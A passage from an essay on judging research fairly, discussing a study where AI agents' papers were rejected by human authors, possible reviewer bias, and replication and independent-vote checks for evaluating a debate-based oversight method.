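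One question was whether researchers can split a language model's "personality" into separate traits and control them by changing the model's internal settings. The other was how to detect when a model that predicts from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. The agents did all the engineering, but the human authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

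When Viet Nguyen reviewed the second paper, he objected to what was in effect an unfair test. The agent had tried a few ways of using the model's internal workings to detect the problem. When they failed, it concluded that no such method could outperform existing ones. Nguyen called this "a huge leap", since the failure of a few versions doesn't refute the whole idea. Ruth says much the same about her critics, and Nguyen also had his own work on the question to defend.

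Readers can judge Nguyen's complaint for themselves, because a handful of failed attempts doesn't prove that something is impossible. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper also objected that six hand-designed statistics could not establish so general a conclusion. Several other faults could be spotted without any expertise. For example, both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them unread.

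The original authors had obvious weaknesses as judges. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. They were also co-authors of the study, and one of them belonged to the core team that designed it. Some members of that team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves very rapidly, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible source of bias. They released the reviews and invited other experts to judge the work. At first they could share the full material for only one of the two projects, because the human-written paper from the other was still unpublished.

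Kirgis and colleagues point out that the AI reviewers may have recognised bad work or may reject everything, and that two bad papers aren't enough to tell which. The same doubt applies to the human authors' rejections, as it does to objections from an originator who always objects. To find out whether the authors would accept a good answer that differed from their own, the researchers could mix in papers by other human teams on the same question and conceal who wrote each one. If the original authors accepted some of those, their rejection of the agents' papers would be stronger evidence that those papers were bad.

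The study also shows how hard it is to find complete outsiders. Six of its 24 authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, where Irving was chief scientist, and Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences helped fund it. These ties give no reason to distrust the study, because it isn't about debate. But someone organising an independent test of debate would keep encountering the same institutions and funders.

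Independent replication can reduce the need for a ruling. With the invented numbers for Ruth's method, a single failure lowers confidence in it from 30 to 19 per cent. If a second team designs its own test and the method fails again, confidence should fall to 11 per cent, and after a third failure to 6 per cent. These figures already allow each test a 40 per cent chance of being unfair, so nobody has to decide which ones were. But this works only if the tests don't share the same faults. If all three teams copied one set-up, so that the tests were either all fair or all unfair, three failures would lower confidence only to 15 per cent, and further copies would barely reduce it. If all three teams prompted a model instead of training it, Ruth's objection would remain almost as strong.

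Holding back the answers protects the scoring. In a sandwiching experiment, the participants either reach the correct answer or they don't, and the originator can't influence the score afterwards. Kirgis and colleagues did something similar by choosing unpublished research, so that the agents couldn't look up what the human authors had found. But held-back answers don't show that the questions were suitable. Everyone could agree on how many questions about a short story the judges got right and still disagree about whether short stories were a good way to test debate.

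Another check takes very little effort and follows directly from the theory of cascades. According to the Ohio State lecture notes, it is sometimes better for experts to wait until a few others have acted. When a test of Ruth's method comes out, five researchers who have read it could each write down whether it was fair, and why, before seeing one another's answers or hearing from her. If each is right two times in three and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 79 per cent of the time, better than an originator whose accuracy is 75 per cent. Ruth would then give her own view. She might point out something all five had missed, such as the sentence about training in her paper, and they could change their minds. But everyone could see what the five had thought before she spoke, and which of her reasons had persuaded them.
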